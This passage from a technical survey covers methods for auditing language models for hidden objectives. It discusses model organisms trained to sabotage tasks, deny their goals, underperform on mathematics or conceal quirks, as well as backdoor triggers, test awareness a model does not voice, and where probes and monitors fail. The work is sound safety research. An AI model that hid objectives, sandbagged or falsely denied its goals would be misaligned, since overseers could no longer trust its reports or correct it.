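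It is **minimal** if every component $v$ matters in some situation, meaning that for some $K$ that does not contain $v$,

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

When a model has two identical circuits, Wang and colleagues' criteria favour the pair together. Each component is necessary once the other circuit is removed, so the pair counts as minimal. A search for the smallest sufficient part would return only one circuit and leave the other in the remainder. "Minimal" therefore means something different here than it does in statistics, and an auditor has to know which meaning a study uses.

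The 26-head circuit passed some of these tests. Every component had at least a small effect, and the circuit matched the model when the researchers removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched deliberately for damaging subsets, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Measuring faithfulness alone did not reveal this problem. A cruder circuit that left out two of the seven classes of head was off by only 0.1, less than the fuller circuit.

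A more recent version of the criteria turns two of them into simple ratios. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, follow earlier work in defining

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

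Here $m$ is a score such as a logit difference, $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit, and $\varnothing$ means that every component is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 (the retention test) and, despite the name, a completeness of 0 (the ablation test). The completeness ratio is much weaker than the 2022 criterion because it covers only the case in which $K$ is the whole circuit. This version has no formula for minimality, and researchers just report how many components the circuit needs.

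Arora and colleagues applied the ratios to Llama 3.1 8B on a grammar task in which the model chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both ratios. The number depends heavily on the choice of unit. Circuits built from the outputs of the same MLP layers, instead of the neurons inside them, had to be about 100 times larger.

One advantage of components over a subspace at a single layer is that a circuit can show intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons that were important when the instruction-tuned version of the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They sorted 23 of these by hand into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In an audit, an intermediate step of this kind could show why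 the model gave its answer.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) separates four standards for calling a circuit minimal. The weakest, quasi-minimality, requires only that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal breaks it. Local minimality requires that removing any single component break it. A locally minimal circuit can still contain a smaller working one, because if two components cancel each other out, removing either could break the circuit while removing both would not. Subset-minimality requires that no smaller working circuit lie inside the one found, and cardinal minimality requires that none exist anywhere in the model. The minimal viable subspace method aims for the equivalent of cardinal minimality, but its search cannot guarantee it.

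Part of a model can also outperform the whole model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how models pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A set of 189 heads did this better alone than the intact model did, while a random set did far worse. On balance, the removed components must have been lowering performance. GPT-2 small has heads that lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training for confident mistakes. An auditor who sees performance improve after removing components has therefore found something that works against the task, but it may only be making the model less confident.

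### Models trained to have small circuits

All these searches try to untangle a model that has already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained models at OpenAI to be less tangled from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

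The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they gave every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a single place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream) an on-off switch. They then trained the switches to minimise the error on the task plus a penalty for every node left on. A node that is off stays fixed at its average value over the pretraining data. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so the training uses a smooth approximation to work out which way to adjust each switch. The researchers were looking for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, roughly equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of 86%.

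Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting the circuits while keeping everything else severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Drori (2026) later replicated the work on short English stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. He confirmed the size advantage clearly on two of three tasks, but also found that the pruning can assemble circuits the original model does not use.

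One of Gao and colleagues' circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains how it works. An early layer computes two signals from the opening mark, one that responds to any quotation mark and one that distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, then copies its type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

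Another circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 connections, decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average, and the full model did close long nested lists wrongly, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit had let them predict a failure outside the prompts they used to find it, which is the kind of prediction an auditor needs. One of the circuit's nodes also takes three distinct values, for text outside any list, in a simple list and in a nested list.

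Sparse weights might also make the boundary between the task and the remainder easier to inspect. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An auditor could check each of the other 32 to see what else those components do. Each neuron in an ordinary model has thousands of connections. The list grows quickly for harder tasks, and the bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) points out that a component can have different functions on different inputs, and tries to explain individual weights over the whole training distribution instead of one task.

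These circuits are also upper bounds, because the pruning often left in nodes with a negligible effect, which Gao and colleagues removed by hand. Explaining each circuit took a researcher about a day. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the approach to a model with about 416 million parameters that predicts steps in computer-checked proofs, but the sparsest version of that model has only 90% of its weights set to zero.

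### What an audit version would add

In these studies, researchers looked for ordinary abilities, such as logic, grammar and closing quotation marks, in models that nobody had trained to have a hidden objective. Their results show that a small part of a model can be enough for a simple task, but they don't show where a hidden objective would be.

In an audit version, researchers could train Qwen3-8B to misjudge syllogisms that mention a certain company, and train a control model on the same problems without the sabotage. In each model, they would fit the smallest subspace that preserves performance on logic, using prompts that do not mention the company. They would then test the sabotaged model on prompts that mention the company, once with only the subspace kept and once with only the subspace removed.

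| | Sabotage survives when only the subspace remains | Sabotage disappears when only the subspace remains |
|---|---|---|
| **Survives when the subspace is gone** | Either part can produce it | The remainder can produce it alone |
| **Disappears when the subspace is gone** | The subspace can produce it alone | It needs both parts |

The test is fairer if the planted behaviour is a wrong answer of "1" or "2", because that uses the same output as the task. Keeping only two dimensions at layer 22 destroys the model's ability to write, so a planted habit such as flattery would vanish wherever the model stored it. But removing the logic subspace reduces the model to guessing, so researchers would have to check that its errors were still more common on prompts about the company before concluding that the sabotage had survived.

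The researchers could also include the trigger in the task. If a tenth of the prompts mention the company and the model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy falls to about 89%. A subspace fitted to the correct answers might leave out the sabotage and score 99%, for a recovery of about 1.26. A subspace fitted to the model's own output would have to preserve the wrong answers, but it would not necessarily need a higher rank, because a single coordinate can represent the altered answer if the model has already combined the sabotage with its verdict by layer 22. Repeating the search at earlier layers would show whether the model ever represents the company and the logic in separate directions.

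Gao and colleagues suggest a related experiment with components. They trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the "quote type" signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close a string with the wrong quotation mark. Building such a translation for everything a frontier model does would take too many resources, so they propose building one for a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking.

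Neither approach yet covers models that reason before they answer. Kean and Boix-Adsera switched off both models' thinking mode to study a single logical inference by itself, and they note that extending the method to long chains of thought would take more computing power. They do not know whether successive reasoning steps use the same subspace or different ones. If a model decides to sabotage a task in the middle of a long chain of thought, a subspace fitted to its final answer may preserve the result of that decision but not how the model made it.

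## Searching the activations left outside the subspace

An auditor who has found a task-sufficient subspace can search the activations outside it for features that the declared task does not explain. This search can find a computation that never affects the output, provided the computation is active on the auditor's prompts. The auditor can also run the compressed model alongside the full one and flag any input on which their outputs differ, which can catch a trigger only if an input contains it.

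### Features that other models do not share

Most of the remainder reflects the model's other abilities, so a search needs a way to set the ordinary part aside. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Rui Wu and Tong Che do this by training one sparse autoencoder on four other models, which serve as references. A shared encoder takes all four models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of features, $z$. A separate linear decoder for each model then reconstructs that model's activations from the list.

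To audit a new model, they keep the features fixed and fit only a linear decoder $D$ for it. Whatever the decoder fails to rebuild is the remainder,

$$r = h - Dz,$$

where $h$ is the new model's activation. They then train a second dictionary on $r$ alone and look at what its features respond to.

Wu and Che worked with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left Mistral out of one panel and Qwen out of another, then audited the omitted models. So that they would know what the audit should find, they used small LoRA adapters to plant three objectives in each audited model: recommending an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's ancient theory of planetary motion, and promoting the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They collected answers to prompts that bring out the objective and to matched prompts that do not, trained the remainder dictionary on both sets,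 and ranked its features by how much more active they were on the first set.

A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the six most distinctive directions at every step of writing, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of answers to none. Pushing only while the model read the prompt had no effect. The matched control answers did not contain the behaviour before or after the push, so they do not show that the models could still answer normally. Wu and Che warn that the intervention can make answers generic.

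Wu and Che also tried two alternatives on Mistral. The best relevant feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the modified model, and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary shared by two models. They attribute the difference to the subtraction, because features for common words and chat formatting go into the shared dictionary and so do not compete with the planted objective. But they also trained the alternatives on different data, using 400 million tokens for the alternatives and about 360 transcripts for the remainder dictionary. In the Mistral dessert test, 59% of the tokens in those transcripts came from the prompts that bring out the objective. A dictionary trained on such concentrated data might have found the dessert without any subtraction. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the same transcripts would show whether the subtraction was needed.

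The researchers also had a large advantage over a real auditor, because they knew which prompts would bring out the objective. An auditor without those prompts would have to start from the remainder on neutral text. Wu and Che built dictionaries from this remainder for the two unmodified models and got 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, each needing its own explanation.

The remainder is so rich because the panel explains less than half of either model. The share of variance left unexplained,

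$$\frac{\|h - Dz\|^2}{\|h - \bar{h}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, was 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. (For the modified Mistral the reported figure is only 0.117, possibly because the two calculations weight the dimensions differently.) Replacing the activations with their reconstruction shifted next-token predictions by 0.43 nats in Mistral and 1.25 in Qwen, so the remainder contains information that both models use for ordinary text. And much of it has nothing to do with being different from the panel. When Qwen was itself a panel member, 0.53 of its variance was still unexplained.

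Because the baseline is other models, an objective that every panel member shares will look normal, and a harmless peculiarity of one model will stand out. In the unmodified Qwen, the remainder contained a cluster of features for emergency powers, media suspension and law-and-order arguments. Suppressing the cluster lowered the rate at which Qwen refused political questions from 100% to 64%, and left 100 unrelated prompts essentially unaffected. Wu and Che present this as a difference between Qwen and four Western-trained models. If the panel had included closer relatives of Qwen, the cluster might have fallen inside the shared subspace and not appeared in the remainder.

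A task subspace would be a much weaker filter. Subtracting the two-dimensional logic subspace from Qwen3-8B leaves 4,094 dimensions, and a dictionary fitted to those would look almost the same as one fitted to the whole model. An auditor could subtract both the task subspace and the shared features, but Wu and Che did not test this. They showed that the planted features lie outside what the panel explains, which is different from lying outside a task-sufficient subspace. The adapters were also small, and an objective that arose gradually during training might not be confined to a single feature.

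### Flagging inputs the compressed model cannot explain

In the two-number model, the direction $(1, 0)$ reproduced the output on every task input but lost the trigger. That loss would mislead an auditor who studied only the compressed model, but it makes comparing that model with the original informative, because their outputs differ when a trigger appears. If the search had returned $(1, 3)$, the compressed model would have kept the trigger and the comparison would have revealed nothing.

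The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed a general version of this idea in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considers a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The model may predict that the cameras will show the diamond because it will be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras. To tell these cases apart, ARC proposes finding an explanation of the model's predictions on trusted data, where nobody tampered, and checking whether the same explanation accounts for each new prediction. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for predictions made for a new reason, even when the input and output look normal.

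A compressed model that passes a retention test is one candidate for such an explanation, although ARC was looking for something more general and had not settled on a definition. Its proposed rule also deals with the problem that several explanations may be sufficient. Suppose $N$ separate mechanisms produce the behaviour on trusted data, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. A set $S$ of them counts as plausibly good if it covers nearly all of the behaviour:

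$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{k=1}^{N} p_k.$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is slightly larger than the share of trusted behaviour that bad mechanisms could have produced. For each new input, the detector picks the plausibly good set that explains the output worst and raises an alarm if that set fails to explain the output.

An auditor applying this rule to the two-number model would judge each input by the worse of $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 3)$, and so would catch the trigger whichever direction a search found first. The auditor could approximate the rule by fitting subspaces from many random starts and flagging an input if any of the compressed models behaves differently from the full model on it.

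The rule can raise false alarms. If 1,000 mechanisms contribute equally and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, it can drop any one of them, and so can flag every normal input. ARC considers this manageable with a smaller $\varepsilon$, and worries more about legitimate behaviour that is new. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted data, a clever defence against a thief looks just as abnormal as tampering. This problem is extreme for a logic subspace. The compressed model fails at almost everything except syllogisms, so the comparison only makes sense for inputs that belong to the declared task.

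Where it does apply, it might detect a deceptive model as it misbehaves. If compression has fixed the decision to behave well as a constant, the compressed and full models would diverge as soon as that decision changed in the full model. ARC expects this kind of detection to be "radically easier" than finding a trigger in advance, because the detector has access to the triggering input. But it is a safeguard for deployment, and an auditor who has to approve a model beforehand may never see such an input.

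### How well anomaly detection has worked

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a test for this problem in December 2023. Its "quirky" models answer correctly when a prompt begins with the name Alice and follow a fixed but unreliable rule when it begins with Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names of each type. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, then had to pick out the Bob-type prompts among hard questions with new names.

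The score is the AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best detectors scored above 0.97 on all the arithmetic tasks, in both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but no detector worked across all models and tasks. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.58 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. On judging the sentiment of a text, neither model's best score exceeded 0.76.

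The detectors did about as well on questions where Bob's rule happens to give the right answer, so they were not just detecting mistakes. In Mistral, for example, a detector based on distance from the average trusted activation scored 0.83 on those questions and 0.79 on questions where the two answers differ. But the detectors' success closely followed how far apart the two groups of prompts lay in the activations. They may have been detecting which kind of name the prompt contained, whether or not the name affected the answer. In most tasks the detectors had done better with the original two names, which supports this suspicion.

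Some of the detectors used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, which is closer to what ARC had in mind, but on average they did no better than detectors that used only the activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a report on the same project, also found no consistent advantage for mechanistic methods, and found that judging whole batches of inputs worked better than judging them one by one. Batch detection suits an auditor reviewing old logs more than a monitor that has to stop the first attack.

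These detectors show that an auditor can often decode a change of behaviour from the activations. None of them compares a full model with a compressed one, so they don't show whether the relevant signal lies outside a task-sufficient subspace.

### Descriptions of activations in plain English

An alarm tells the auditor that something is unusual but not what it is. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

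$$\|h - R(V(h))\|^2.$$

This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude and then penalised the writer for departing from that style. The finished descriptions recover 60 to 80% of the variance.

The researchers used the tool to look for test awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 does not mention. They had it describe the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten no response mentioned being tested. In real coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50), and both sessions were about designing evaluations. One safety test gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Opus declined without voicing suspicion, but the tool's description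 of the activations at one token read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can check such a description against what the model represents, so the researchers changed things that should affect the model's awareness of being tested. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged.

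Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that rebuilding an activation tests only whether a description is sufficient to identify it. A description can pass this test and still be wrong about what the activation does. In their example, the first part of a description is that a state responds to words like "sorry", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part, so the second could be false without making the reconstruction worse. Cutting every description down to its minimal sufficient form would remove clauses the reconstructor doesn't need, but not a false clause whose wording happens to improve the reconstruction.

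They object that the checks behind the awareness result don't show that the model believes it is being tested, since a state that represents artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes in the same way. That seems right, but a weaker conclusion is still useful to an auditor. If the activations distinguish tests from real use and the responses don't mention the difference, good behaviour in the tests is less reassuring. However, the distinction, like an inference about who the user is, isn't by itself evidence of a hidden objective.

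The descriptions did better in a test where the researchers knew the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate the reward-model exploiter from Anthropic's auditing game without access to its training data. Agents that could chat with the model and read the descriptions sometimes identified the root cause. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text did not help agents do this. Typically, the agent got the model to show one of its biases, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias, without needing to ask about reward models. The choice of layer mattered, because descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The descriptions also did not help agents find significantly more of the 52 biases.

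These results also concern what someone can decode from the full activation at one layer. The researchers did not remove a task-sufficient subspace and check whether they could still read the test awareness from what remained. In the chocolate case, the knowledge that the bias exploits a reward model could lie inside or outside such a subspace. The text descriptions also fail to recover 20 to 40% of the variance, and an objective that the model cannot put into words might be there.

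### Probes for sabotage and false denials

Each activation takes about 500 tokens of text to describe. A probe needs far less compute, but somebody has to train it on labelled examples. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know to be false. In most cases the falsehood is visible in the transcript, as when an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says that it answered accurately. The researchers trained probes to recognise these falsehoods from activations at six layers.

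They then tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to pursue a second one. After each action, they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's output for the answer "No" with its output for "Yes". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a set of such sabotage scenarios, while the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text reached 0.977. The gap was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. However, the agents' instructions stated the secret task outright, so the activations only had to retain something from the prompt.

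Hidden objectives that come from training are a harder case. The researchers tested eight models that had been trained to have one and deny it. Two of these models can deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other falsely, so a monitor can't tell from the text which denial is false. The probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 in five of the models, and 0.81 and 0.83 in two more. In the eighth, which was trained to underperform at mathematics, the AUROC was 0.63. It rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour, and the researchers suspect that without one the model doesn't represent itself as having the goal.

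One of the eight promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described such a customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the probe caught 2%, no better than chance. The goal was still in the weights, but reading the activations did not reveal it. This is the absent-trigger problem, which affects a search of the whole activation as much as a search of the remainder.

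The model's outputs also contained the information that the probes used. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the probes with a score calculated from two output probabilities: that the model would admit, and that it would deny, having lied when asked whether its last answer was truthful. Across the eight models, the score's median AUROC was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe. So an exact minimal representation of the model's output on that follow-up question would have to keep much of the signal. For the original task, the signal might still lie outside the task subspace, but the researchers did not fit one, and their probes show only that the signal can be decoded from the activations.

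### Whether internal tools beat asking the model

Any of these tools can look more useful than it is if the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando*, released in April 2026, controls for this with 720 small models. Each model makes yes-or-no decisions using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give no explanation, and some learned to confidently describe a different rule. An AI agent sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with one tool's output, and predicts the rest. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

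| What the agent gets besides ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Asking worked best when the models were truthful and was slightly worse than useless when they were not. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the decision, added roughly four to six points in every condition. A simpler gradient method added just under three points. The remaining internal tools, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, made no reliable difference. A proof in the paper limits what any tool can add. If $Y$ is the decision to be predicted, $X$ the new prompt, $D$ the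 decisions already seen, $E$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output, then

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \,|\, D, E, X)}.$$

A tool therefore cannot help the auditor if it adds no information about the decision beyond what the transcript shows, even if it reveals a lot about the model.

Most of the tools had this weakness. In one scenario, the researchers worked out what determined the importance each tool gave to a fact. For relevance patching, whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation, and which fact it was explained 3%. For the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the output, the figures were 2% and 47%. The logit lens mostly detected that the prompt mentioned a fact, such as a car's colour, whether or not that fact affected the decision.

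*Pando* doesn't test a search of the activations outside the subspace, because its hidden rule produces the outputs and a task-sufficient reduction would keep it. Relevance patching, the benchmark's winning method, would probably do badly on those activations. It relies on gradients, which measure influence on the output, so it would score a computation that the model never expresses near zero, even on prompts where that computation is active. An auditor looking for such a computation has to rely on dictionaries, descriptions or probes, and the dictionaries in *Pando* did not reveal even a rule that the model was using.

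## What survives when the weights are compressed

So far the auditor has looked for a hidden objective in what a reduction leaves out, but when weights are compressed, the objective may be in what is kept. An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can subtract the old weights from the new ones and compress only the difference. Most of the model's ordinary ability cancels out, so the largest part of the difference, which compression keeps, may be the behaviour that fine-tuning added.

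### Cutting a weight change to rank one

The standard tool is singular value decomposition, or SVD. For one weight matrix, let $\Delta W$ be the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before. SVD writes it as a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

with the strengths $\sigma_i$ in descending order. Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds a multiple of one direction, $u_i$, to its output. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. Rank truncation keeps the first few pieces and drops the rest. No other matrix of the same rank comes closer to $\Delta W$ in total squared error.

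The stable rank shows how much a cut to rank one would lose:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The first piece holds a share $1/s$ of the squared size of the change, where $s$ is the stable rank. Strengths of 10, 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.1, so the first piece holds 91%. Two equal strengths give a stable rank of 2, so the first piece holds half.

In 2026, researchers tried rank-one truncation on the 56 AuditBench models. Sheshadri and colleagues had trained one adapter to instil each behaviour and a second to stop the model disclosing it, then added the two. In one document-trained model, which flatters Anthropic researchers, most of the combined weight changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

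The researchers cut every matrix in the weight change to rank one, added the result to the original model, and asked it 15 general questions that invited it to admit unusual habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses, and another model checked the guesses against the planted behaviour. Over nine repetitions, the success rates were 85 to 98% for the document-trained models and 18 to 38% for the transcript-trained ones. The flatterer gave a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much when it had its full weight change, but with the rank-one version it said it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations.

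It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from the truncation. Text completion, the best of the original AuditBench tools, had already reached 83 to 87% on the document-trained models. It did so without the original model's weights and with a weaker investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. Giving GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 questions would separate the effect of the truncation from that of the better investigator.

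The method also depends on the model's ability to describe itself. The transcript-trained models rarely stated their behaviour even before the training against confession, so they would still rarely state it if the concealment were removed perfectly. The failures clustered among behaviours that need a particular context, such as slipping messages into synthetic training data, which a general question about unusual habits doesn't supply.

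### Whether the quirk outweighs its concealment

The researchers hypothesise that the strongest component of the weight change encodes the quirk and the weaker components encode the training to conceal it. If so, cutting the change to rank one would keep the quirk and discard the concealment. They did not test this, and they acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate two behaviours so neatly.

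Some training details make the hypothesis plausible. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour on 40,000 documents or 6,000 transcripts, in batches of eight, so document-trained quirks received 5,000 updates and transcript-trained quirks received 750. More updates could make the quirk larger relative to its concealment, which fits the better results on the document-trained models. But the second adapter's training data also included demonstrations of the quirk, so the two adapters do not correspond cleanly to two behaviours.

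There is a geometric difficulty too. Suppose the quirk adds $3ab^\top$ to a weight matrix and the concealment adds $cd^\top$, where all four vectors have unit length. If $a$ is perpendicular to $c$ and $b$ to $d$, SVD recovers exactly these two pieces and the cut removes the concealment. If both changes respond to the same input direction, so that $d = b$, their sum is

$$3ab^\top + cb^\top = (3a + c)\,b^\top.$$

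This already has rank one, so the cut removes nothing. Concealment has to act on questions about the quirk, and some overlap of this kind seems likely.

Anyone with the two separate adapters could check which of them the strongest piece resembles. Shrinking the whole weight change evenly would be another useful control. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) do this in *How to Train Your Model Organism* to make planted flaws less damaging to the rest of the model, multiplying the adapter by a number $q$ between 0 and 1. In a medical model with a planted age bias, the bias was about as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as at full strength, and fell below their threshold at 0.6. If evenly shrunken AuditBench models confessed as readily as truncated ones, the order of the singular values would not explain the result.

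Unlearning, which is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, is a better-studied case of a small, late change that compression can undo. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, took models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter books and rounded their weights to 4 bits, a routine way to save memory. Models trained with unlearning methods that also try to preserve other abilities retained 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after it.

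*QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Rounding replaces each weight with the nearest of a few evenly spaced values, a distance $\Delta$ apart. An update much smaller than $\Delta$ often leaves the rounded weight unchanged. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, an update of size $\delta < \Delta$ changes the rounded weight with probability $\delta/\Delta$, so updates of size $\Delta/10$ leave 90% of the rounded weights unchanged. Unlearning methods make small updates to avoid harming the model. Zhang and colleagues found peak learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less in three popular benchmarks, compared with $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the original training of Llama 3 8B.

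If concealment consisted of small weight updates, rounding the weights might undo it in the same way, and an auditor could try this without having the original model. But a developer can design against rounding. *KUDA* (2026) describes an unlearning method whose effect survived rounding to both 8 and 4 bits, with no consistent recovery of the unlearned knowledge.

### Choosing the rank

The reward-model exploiter from Anthropic's auditing game was a harder test of rank truncation because its weight changes have much higher stable ranks. The investigator found none of the 52 biases at rank one, and three at each of ranks two and three, out of ten allowed guesses. At rank three it also began to suggest that the biases were related to reward models. The self-describing add-on of Shenoy and colleagues found far more of the biases but did not make this connection. An auditor with an unknown model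 would have to try several ranks and would not know which of the resulting models to trust.

The direction that matters may also be much weaker than the strongest one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, take the 20 strongest output directions from the changes to two matrices in every layer, record the normal range of activity along each, and flag any input that falls outside it. They tested models with a planted trigger, including some with fully retrained weights and some trained on poisoned human feedback. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered responses, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because ordinary users' text often contained the trigger words. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, the direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from the rest was the twelfth strongest in its matrix,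 so compressing the change to rank one would have deleted it.

Ordinary training can spread a change much more widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) measured the difference between two checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on code. The ten strongest pieces in each layer held only 10 to 19% of the squared change, and the change was almost uniform from the third layer to the last. An auditor therefore can't rely on a hidden objective being the largest piece. The result doesn't prove that such an objective would be equally spread out, because a small piece can control an important behaviour.

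### Planted behaviours and natural ones

The success on AuditBench may reflect how researchers plant behaviours more than how easy hidden objectives are to find in general. Julian Minder and colleagues raised this problem in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their AI agent identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of model organisms when given the activation differences and five prompts. The best agent without the activation differences identified it in 39%, although it could send 50 prompts.

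To test whether the traces came from overfitting, the researchers reset the activations along the direction of the average difference to their values before fine-tuning. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Training on thousands of documents about one subject had apparently made the models more likely to predict that subject, even in unrelated text.

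These traces remained readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the raw pretrained one, a comparison that also picks up all of the model's chatbot training. Chatbot training alone left little or no readable trace. The researchers therefore recommended mixing unrelated text into the training of model organisms. Adding one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably. With equal parts, the agents failed on average, but some models learned the planted facts less well.

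Later work suggests that mixing is not a dependable fix. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Eight comparisons tested whether mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data affected how easily the quirk could be read with an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing made the quirk harder to read in two comparisons, easier in two, and made no real difference in the other four.

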